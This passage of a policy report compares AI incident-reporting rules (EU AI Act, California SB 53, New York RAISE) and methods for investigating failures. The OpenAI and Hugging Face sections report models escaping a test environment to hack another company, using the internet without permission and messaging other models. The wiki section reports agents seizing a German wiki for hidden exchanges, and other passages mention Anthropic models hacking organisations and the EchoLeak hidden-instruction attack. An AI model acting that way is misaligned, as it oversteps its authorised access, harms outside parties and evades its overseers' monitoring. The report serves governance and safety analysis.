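- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A dangerous output that somebody catches in time is therefore not a serious incident, however bad the result might have been.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They have at most 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one of the aims.

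High-risk systems include some used for sensitive work in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and some built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

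Providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 of the Act yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A lawyer could argue that the article itself already applies, since it is in the chapter on market monitoring, apart from the main high-risk requirements.

These rules may never apply to the insurer's claims assistant. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, and the assistant does neither. Older laws are more likely to apply. If the insurer operates in the EU, data protection law generally gives it 72 hours to notify the authority that it has sent medical reports to strangers. DORA also requires financial firms to report major IT incidents, whether or not AI caused them.

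### The duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

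The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines. These include 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission adopted a reporting template in November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert notes that its fields follow the code.

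The main weakness of Article 55 is that its duties begin only when a provider puts a model on the market. A developer may use a more capable model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

### The wording of California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires "frontier developers" to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Frontier developers are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

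The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

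A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Secondary accounts disagree about whether property damage counts when someone steals a model's weights, because the act defines a critical safety incident in two places. The definition used for reporting requires death or bodily injury, while the one in the whistleblower protections also includes property damage. Gomez and colleagues quote the whistleblower definition when they criticise the reporting rule for requiring proof of harm. Their criticism is stronger with the correct wording, because a theft that cost a company $500 million but injured nobody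 would not be reportable under the first category of the reporting definition.

The report can be short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report but are not subject to this penalty.

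### What is in force in December 2026

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a much higher threshold of harm for reporting, but Sidhu and colleagues note that its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois uses the same definition in its law, SB 315. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

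| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
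| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Reporting deadlines depend on when someone becomes aware of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may discover a breach a month late and still report it on time.

### A test of ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules of this kind catch the right events. They built their own procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, after considering 27 possible factors drawn from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields. It has eight criteria:

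1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of weights or loss of the developer's control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. Has it done recognised harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
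7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault other systems or countries may share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident is escalated directly. Otherwise, it generally has to be both severe and international to be escalated. Less serious cases can lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help. The researchers then applied the procedure to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available.

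| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; websites that planted disinformation in chatbots' training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
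| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military use of AI to identify targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. Gomez and colleagues used the difficult cases and existing laws to identify four design patterns that they argue cause incidents to go undetected.

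Waiting for confirmed harm before reporting an incident is a problem because a developer often can't see the harm. Assessing each incident separately misses small harms that add up. SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no rule for combining related incidents.

A reporting threshold can be too unclear to apply, or too high. Before a developer can report a breach of fundamental rights under the EU Act, it has to work out which obligations apply and what would count as breaking each one. California's thresholds are clear, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both. Rules that treat every harm as a separate event also miss continuous harms, which some researchers would monitor against a set tolerance.

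The results can't show how often real laws miss incidents. The researchers chose the ten cases to cover particular kinds of risk, and two of the cases concern related Russian operations. Even in a random sample of ten, five escalations would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 24% to 76%. The team that wrote the criteria also judged whether they had worked, because there was no independent answer for each case. Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, are doubtful even by the paper's own standards, because neither scored above level 3 in any category.

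The test also applied the researchers' own procedure, not the EU Act or SB 53. Their criticism of those laws depends mainly on the legal texts. The texts support the first pattern, since nearly every trigger in both laws requires actual harm. The main exception is California's rule on deceptive models. A much better test came three months after the April 2026 cut-off for their legal review.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

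In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Nobody had told the models to attack another company. According to OpenAI (2026), they were apparently looking for answers to the test.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident therefore happened mainly during testing, before deployment, although it harmed an outside company. The models obtained a limited amount of private data.

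Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July, eight days after the models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, led to an investigation. OpenAI connected the activity to the breach on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

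Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw a model using the internet without permission and leaving messages for other models. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is encouraging but probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. OpenAI has also adopted clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who may stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

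Anthropic disclosed similar events on 31 July. Its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported that day.

### Why California's law did not cover the breach

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which ruled out the first three categories of reportable incident and left only the one for deceptive models.

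Soon after the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions for mandatory reporting, all of which must hold at once. They thought the models might have used deception, but might also have just tried everything that could solve the task. The exclusion for tests arguably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

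OpenAI's August account strengthens the case on that last condition, because the company called the breach a "warning shot" and acknowledged that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. Even so, it is much harder to show that a breach materially raised the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage than to show that it was alarming. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a regulator would often need the missing report to decide whether the conditions were met.

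The models did real damage to another company's systems, so the breach was an incident rather than a near miss, and the OECD's incident monitor classifies it as one (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). California's law therefore leaves out some actual harm as well as potential harm. This strongly supports the pattern of under-detection that Gomez and colleagues described. Under their third criterion, which includes loss of the developer's control, the breach would probably have been escalated immediately.

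State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the problem with its definition of a critical safety incident on the decision to settle for a narrower law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill. Correcting the definition will probably require new legislation. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

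### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident but might not cover future ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement strengthens the case for a duty to report, because OpenAI had already released that model. If the research model alone had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that Article 55 did not apply. The code's 5-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have fallen on 25 July if the period began on 20 July.

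A second case was harder to classify. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months, making about 18,000 posts and using it to exchange messages. Outside researchers found this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so the code set no obvious deadline for reporting it.

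OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report. The Commission confirmed that it had received the report but would not say when, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay, as required. A spokesperson added that such reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with evaluations, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims for itself. That seems essential, since OpenAI's monitoring was late to detect one of these incidents and outsiders found the other.

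### Should near misses be reportable?

According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI law imposes a general duty to report near misses. The best argument for such a duty is that authorities would learn of a danger while there is still time to act. Arnold and Llerena point out that if developers report only mass deaths or enormous losses, governments will learn little they would not already know. Developers also see most hazards first and, Gomez and colleagues argue, have the least incentive to disclose them.

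The first objection to making insurers report every near miss is the number of reports. The claims office has about 120 near misses a week, or 6,240 a year. If 100 similar insurers had to report all of theirs, an authority would receive 624,000 reports a year. It would need about 60 full-time staff to spend ten minutes reading each one, and most of the reports would describe a refusal that a handler had corrected in time.

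Legal exposure is a harder problem. A company that reports a near miss creates a written admission that a safeguard failed, which a regulator or claimant might later use against it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but it gives the company no immunity. The state can also pass reports to other agencies, and the officials who may do so include the Attorney General, who is the only official who can sue for penalties.

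A duty to report near misses may lead companies to monitor their systems less carefully. If the duty applies only to problems that a company discovers, the company with the best monitoring will have the most to report. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If an assessment can trigger a report but no law sets a minimum standard for it, a developer has a reason to do it badly or not at all. A near-miss rule would therefore also need to require a minimum level of monitoring.

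The late-May signs at OpenAI support both sides of the debate over a legal duty to report serious near misses. They appeared more than six weeks before the breach, and an outside expert who had read about them might have recognised the danger. But the people responsible for responding in July had not understood what the signs meant, so a legal duty might not have produced a report.

The objections are much stronger against a duty to report every near miss than against a duty to report a short list of dangerous ones. The list could include theft of a model's weights, escape from a test environment and unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena suggest a broader test, based on whether an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a field such as biology or cybersecurity, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The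 Hugging Face breach meets all three conditions, while a corrected refusal at the claims office would normally meet none.

### Voluntary and confidential channels

Other near misses could go through channels with less legal risk. One precedent is aviation's voluntary scheme, in which NASA removes names from reports and the regulator waives some penalties. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. An AI scheme would need a neutral body that developers trust. Removing names would also be less effective than in aviation, because there are so few AI developers that an expert could often guess which company had trained the model.

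To reduce the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena propose letting developers report less urgent events periodically, combine similar ones and leave out identifying details. After a serious event, developers could send a short notice at once and a full account when the emergency is over. Regulators would need authority to adjust the rules and to investigate when a report leaves out something important.

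California already has a confidential channel for some of this information. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal problems with unreleased models, but only if the developer's assessment includes those problems. The law also restricts who may read the summaries, and its provision on passing reports to other agencies does not mention them.

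Authorities can also learn of incidents from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. Large developers must also let these staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The Commission has launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers. Employees can use such channels to report what a company has chosen not to, although they still risk their careers if the protection fails.

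In September, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing misbehaviour by its systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Its planned framework would cover incidents during training, testing and deployment, a broader range than existing laws cover. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that expanding those laws would be a more lasting solution. OpenAI's record this year supports his caution. Although it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, it confirmed the wiki case only after outsiders had found it.

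*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California will need to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with company names removed. If the state keeps its current threshold, that summary will leave out breaches like the one at Hugging Face.

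## Investigating incidents and learning from them

An authority that receives an incident report often doesn't learn why the incident happened. The organisations that built and ran the system usually have to find the cause. Their investigators preserve the evidence, rebuild the timeline, separate the trigger from the contributing causes and test their explanation by reproducing the fault. They then assign corrections and check some weeks later that the corrections worked.

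One near miss at the claims office needs this kind of investigation. The assistant read a $9,000 repair invoice as $900,000. The payment needed a second signature and the second signer refused, so nobody lost money.

### Preserving evidence and rebuilding the timeline

The insurer copies the evidence before anyone corrects the claim, since a correction could overwrite the faulty draft. It saves the claim's log, the scanned invoice and the text the assistant received, which may not match the scan. The same day, it asks the provider to keep its own records, including its list of recent model changes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store full logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They also recommend a longer default period for agents that do risky work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

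| When | What happened | How the insurer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | The insurer installs a new version of its scanning software | Change log |
| Tuesday, 9:12 | The software reads "$9,000.00" on a faint invoice as "900000" | The scan and the text, side by side |
| 9:13 | The assistant drafts a payment of $900,000, with a score of 0.97 | The assistant's log |
| 9:40 | A handler approves the draft without opening the invoice | Inferred, because the log has no record of her opening it |
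| 9:41 | The payment system holds the payment | Payment log |
| 11:05 | The second signer opens the invoice and refuses | Her own account |

The entry for 9:40 is only an inference. The handler may have looked at a paper copy, so the investigators should ask her before they write that she didn't check.

Times can be uncertain too. Sidhu and colleagues describe one solution, which is to mark each date in a report as known, estimated or unknown. They also note that the European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define the term. The insurer's near miss ended at 11:05, but the scanning software kept dropping decimal points until someone replaced the software.

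### Trigger and contributing causes

The trigger is the event that sets off a failure, in this case the faint invoice. Contributing causes make the failure possible or let it continue. If the insurer investigated only the trigger, it would ask claimants for clearer invoices and leave the contributing causes in place.

Ezell and colleagues adapted a framework from research on human error in accidents to find the causes of incidents involving AI agents. It divides these causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

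| Cause | What it covers | In the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the software around the model | The scanning software drops decimal points, and no instruction tells the assistant to compare invoices with estimates |
| Contextual factors | How people define the task, the tools, the available information | The invoice is faint |
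| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The file contains an estimate for $9,000, but the assistant drafts $900,000 |

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come just before the harm. The repair depends on the kind of cognitive error. If the assistant overlooked the estimate, it made an error of observation. If it read the estimate but didn't recognise that the two amounts should match, it made an error of understanding. If it recognised the conflict and chose the invoice anyway, it made an error of decision. If it chose $9,000 but entered the wrong number, it made an error of action. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe observable behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

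The boundaries between categories are not strict. The scanning software could also count as context, because it supplies information to the assistant. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a fix.

A more serious limitation is that the framework has no separate category for the handler who approved the draft or the manager who set her targets. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite, has categories for supervision and organisational influences. The insurer should add both, since a target of 40 claims a day may explain an unopened invoice better than anything about the model.

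The framework also requires evidence that outsiders rarely have. Ezell and colleagues applied it to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that hid instructions in an email. They could tell that the surrounding software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a genuine request or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two errors need different fixes, and an investigator would need Microsoft's logs and the model's written reasoning to determine which one occurred.

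### Reproducing a fault that comes and goes

Investigators test an explanation by recreating the fault and then removing the suspected cause. This is difficult with language models because the same input can produce different outputs. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a single rerun will usually miss it, and investigators need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The insurer runs the invoice 40 times under each of three conditions, changing one thing at a time.

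| What the assistant receives | Wrong drafts in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| The original text and instructions | 28 |
| The same, with the decimal point restored | 0 |
| The original text, with an instruction to compare invoices with estimates | 3 |

In 12 of the first 40 runs, the assistant used the estimate and drafted the right amount. Someone who tried the invoice only once would therefore have had a 30% chance of seeing a correct draft, and might have dismissed the near miss as a one-off. The second row is strong evidence that the missing decimal point caused the error. The third row suggests that a new instruction would help a lot but wouldn't be enough. The insurer's old scanning software keeps the decimal point when it processes the same scan, so the update introduced the fault.

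Ezell and colleagues write that investigators may need the exact version of the model and the surrounding system to reproduce a fault faithfully. Investigators may also need settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices. For severe incidents, developers might have to give investigators secure access to the model's internal workings. An insurer that rents a model will rarely get all of this, though its contract may give it the old version.

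### Three faults at Anthropic

Even a developer with full access can struggle to reproduce a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains why some of Claude's answers had worsened since August. The causes were in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Start | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | Fix released from 4 September |
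| Output corruption | 25 August | Unlikely characters became probable, so Thai or Chinese could appear in an English answer | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Late August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word or word fragment | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

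A small error rate can affect many people because each person sends many messages. The errors also came in clusters because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

The compiler fault shows the difference between a trigger and an underlying cause. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had hidden. The fault's behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

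Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also acknowledged relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If a fault then affects 0.8% of requests and makes every affected answer wrong, the score falls by about 0.7 percentage points. The standard error of the score is 0.95 points, so nobody could distinguish this fall from chance.

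Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it said it would run continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also planned better tools for investigating user feedback. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, and replaced the approximate method for finding the most probable words with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. The change of method is the most convincing because it removes a cause of error, while the other changes only make errors easier to find.

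Anthropic wrote the account itself, but it includes unflattering details, and public notices from the time support part of it. For instance, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that one fault had also affected the model Opus 3. The account gives the same date for the second compiler rollback.

### A second review seven months later

On 23 April 2026 Anthropic published a review of comparable detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces new complaints to three changes in its products:

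- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. A broader set of tests later linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

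As in 2025, early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and one hid it in most sessions.

The earlier corrections may still have worked, since they mainly concerned the infrastructure that runs the models, which operated normally in 2026. But the broader weakness remained. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and users again noticed a decline that the evaluations had missed.

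This time Anthropic turned more of its lessons into conditions for launch. Every change to Claude Code's standing instructions must now go through a broad set of tests for each model. Changes that might make the model less capable also need a waiting period and a gradual release. Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on the old memory bug. Given all the relevant code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. An organisation can test any new check by finding out whether it would have caught the fault that prompted it.

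Outside investigators may publish what a company leaves out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, compares OpenAI's technical report on the breach with a separate one by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He points out that, unlike METR's report, OpenAI's quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning.

### Turning a near miss into lasting checks

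Before the insurer decides on corrections, it looks for other cases. The payment limit stops only amounts above $50,000, so it misses a hundredfold error on any invoice under $500. Ordinary software compares all 30,000 drafts since the scanning update with the repair estimates and finds four more amounts that are 100 times too high. Handlers had corrected three of them, but the insurer had paid the fourth, sending $32,000 for a $320 invoice. While investigating a near miss, it has therefore found an incident.

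The insurer returns to the old scanning software the same day. It could also remind handlers to open every invoice, but that would rely on the check that has just failed. The lasting corrections are these:

| Kind of check | What the insurer adds | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | The faint invoice and 50 variants, 20 runs each, after any change to the model, instructions or scanning software | Head of testing, two weeks |
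| Monitor | A daily count of drafts at least ten times the repair estimate | Data team, one week |
| Revised threshold | A second signature above $50,000 or above twice the estimate | Head of payments, three days |
| Launch criterion | New scanning software must read 1,000 faint invoices without changing an amount | Head of IT, before the next update |

The launch criterion specifies faint invoices because a random sample would probably miss the known errors. They affected 5 claims in 30,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 15% chance of including one. The insurer tests the criterion by applying it to the faulty version of the scanning software, which should fail.

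The investigation stays open until someone has checked the results of the changes. If errors had continued at the old rate of five in three weeks, the chance of seeing none in three weeks would be under 1%, so three weeks without errors is good evidence that the changes worked. A broken monitor would also show no errors, so the insurer plants a few faulty amounts to check that the monitor counts them. The insurer should also check how often the new signature rule delays correct payments. If it delays hundreds a week, signers will soon approve payments without looking.

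### What public incident databases can show

Another insurer may have the same scanning fault without knowing it. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database can give organisations failures to test for, but they are less useful for finding causes. Outsiders seldom know the exact technical causes of an incident, so *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a method for experts to infer the likely ones. A database can also group failures that need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same type of driverless car with similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign.

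Databases are even less reliable for judging whether a danger is growing. More reports may mean that systems have become more dangerous, more people use them, or journalists are paying more attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations using methods from disease surveillance. It defines six phases for a type of incident, starting with no known cases, moving through rapid growth to a persistent problem, and ending when incidents are rare and under effective control.

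Driverless cars provided a test, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each of 85 months twice, once using the AI Incident Database and once using the state's collision records. The two matched in 15.3% of months, or 13. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match:

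κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A large part of the disagreement comes from the 46 months when the database had no incidents, while the state recorded at least one collision every month. Even in the other 39 months, only 13 phases matched, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Reporting delays don't explain the disagreement either. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, which rose to 0.199 with a two-month lag but was still not statistically significant.

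The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database because its series included crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, which the state's records would not cover. The paper also gives the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. Still, the agreement is so poor that phase labels assigned automatically from media reports are a bad basis for policy.

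The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use accounts for the incidents, but a fall at least this steep would appear by chance about 27% of the time, so the mileage data support their conclusion less strongly than they suggest.

The paper argues that experts can do better by reading the reports. Experts reading the database identified Waymo's arrival in California, the expansion of its rival Cruise in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. The last two roughly match shifts in the state's records, which came about six months before the expansion and two months before the withdrawal. This is weak evidence for expert judgement, since the readers already knew the industry's history. The paper also acknowledges that they identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in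 how dangerous each car was.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no official record to check against, so they used the popularity of open-source tools as a rough measure of use. They found a rise in March 2022 that lasted for the remaining 43 months, and the result held when they varied the settings of their analysis. Their label for the problem was less certain. Under their six-phase rules it counted as under control, but they overrode that label because no measure had been shown to reduce the problem at a structural level. The override is defensible, but a regulator might respond very differently to the two labels.

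### When public records contain no sign of monitoring

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the same database to ask whether organisations had been monitoring the systems that failed. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and searched the reports and other data for evidence of measures set out in EU law and NIST's framework. In 77.1% of incidents they found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and classified these as non-compliant.

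That label is too strong, because companies may do monitoring that public reports don't mention. If a newspaper reports that an insurer wrongly refused a flood claim, the reporter has little reason to add that the insurer audits 500 drafts a week, and the study would find no monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence can reflect gaps in reporting, and that the database probably leaves out many problems that companies find and fix privately. The study also can't show that companies broke the law, since many of the incidents happened before the Act existed and its high-risk rules still don't apply.

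Mumtaz and colleagues found full or partial compliance with the EU's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations had detected through their own monitoring, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. They suggest that internal monitoring may directly improve compliance. But they used the method of detection as part of their test for whether monitoring existed, so a large gap was partly built into the comparison.

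The 77.1% therefore measures what the public can learn about monitoring after an incident. To find out how many companies monitor their systems, researchers would have to inspect internal records from a representative sample of companies, including those with no publicised failure.

### Sharing reports between organisations

A better system would collect reports directly from the people who run and use AI, which medicine calls adverse-event reporting. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, examines how this could work for AI. The paper recommends starting with mandatory reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events, mainly from core developers, and accepting voluntary reports of other problems from everyone else. It also recommends giving researchers access to the data. In medicine, a partnership between universities and regulators found reactions to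 cancer drugs that clinical trials had missed.

Reports are hard to combine unless they have common fields. Sidhu and colleagues compared the templates of the European Commission, the OECD and CSET. All three cover the timeline, the system, the cause and the harm, but in different levels of detail. The Commission asks for the exact product and version, while the OECD asks more about how people were using it. The Commission starts with open questions about what went wrong and expects root causes only in the final report. That suits the claims office, where staff knew on the first morning that the amount was wrong but not that a scanner had caused the error.

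Separate reporting systems can also create extra work. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them duplicates.

Exposure figures, which show how much people use a system, are just as important. Suppose one insurer reports 5 wrong payment amounts in 30,000 claims and another reports 20 in 400,000. The second made more errors but had a lower error rate, about 5 per 100,000 claims compared with 17. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that without usage statistics, reports can't show how large a risk is. Companies may regard those statistics as commercial secrets, so a neutral body might have to collect them in confidence and publish only the rates.

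People and companies also need a reason to report incidents. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries and found that few reporting systems both teach safety lessons and hold companies accountable, because the threat of a penalty discourages reports. US railways set up a no-blame scheme similar to aviation's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI may turn out more like rail than aviation, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

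Legal protection might persuade more people to report incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though they might not act as they said. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. If the insurer did that, its investigators might never learn that the scanner had dropped a decimal point.
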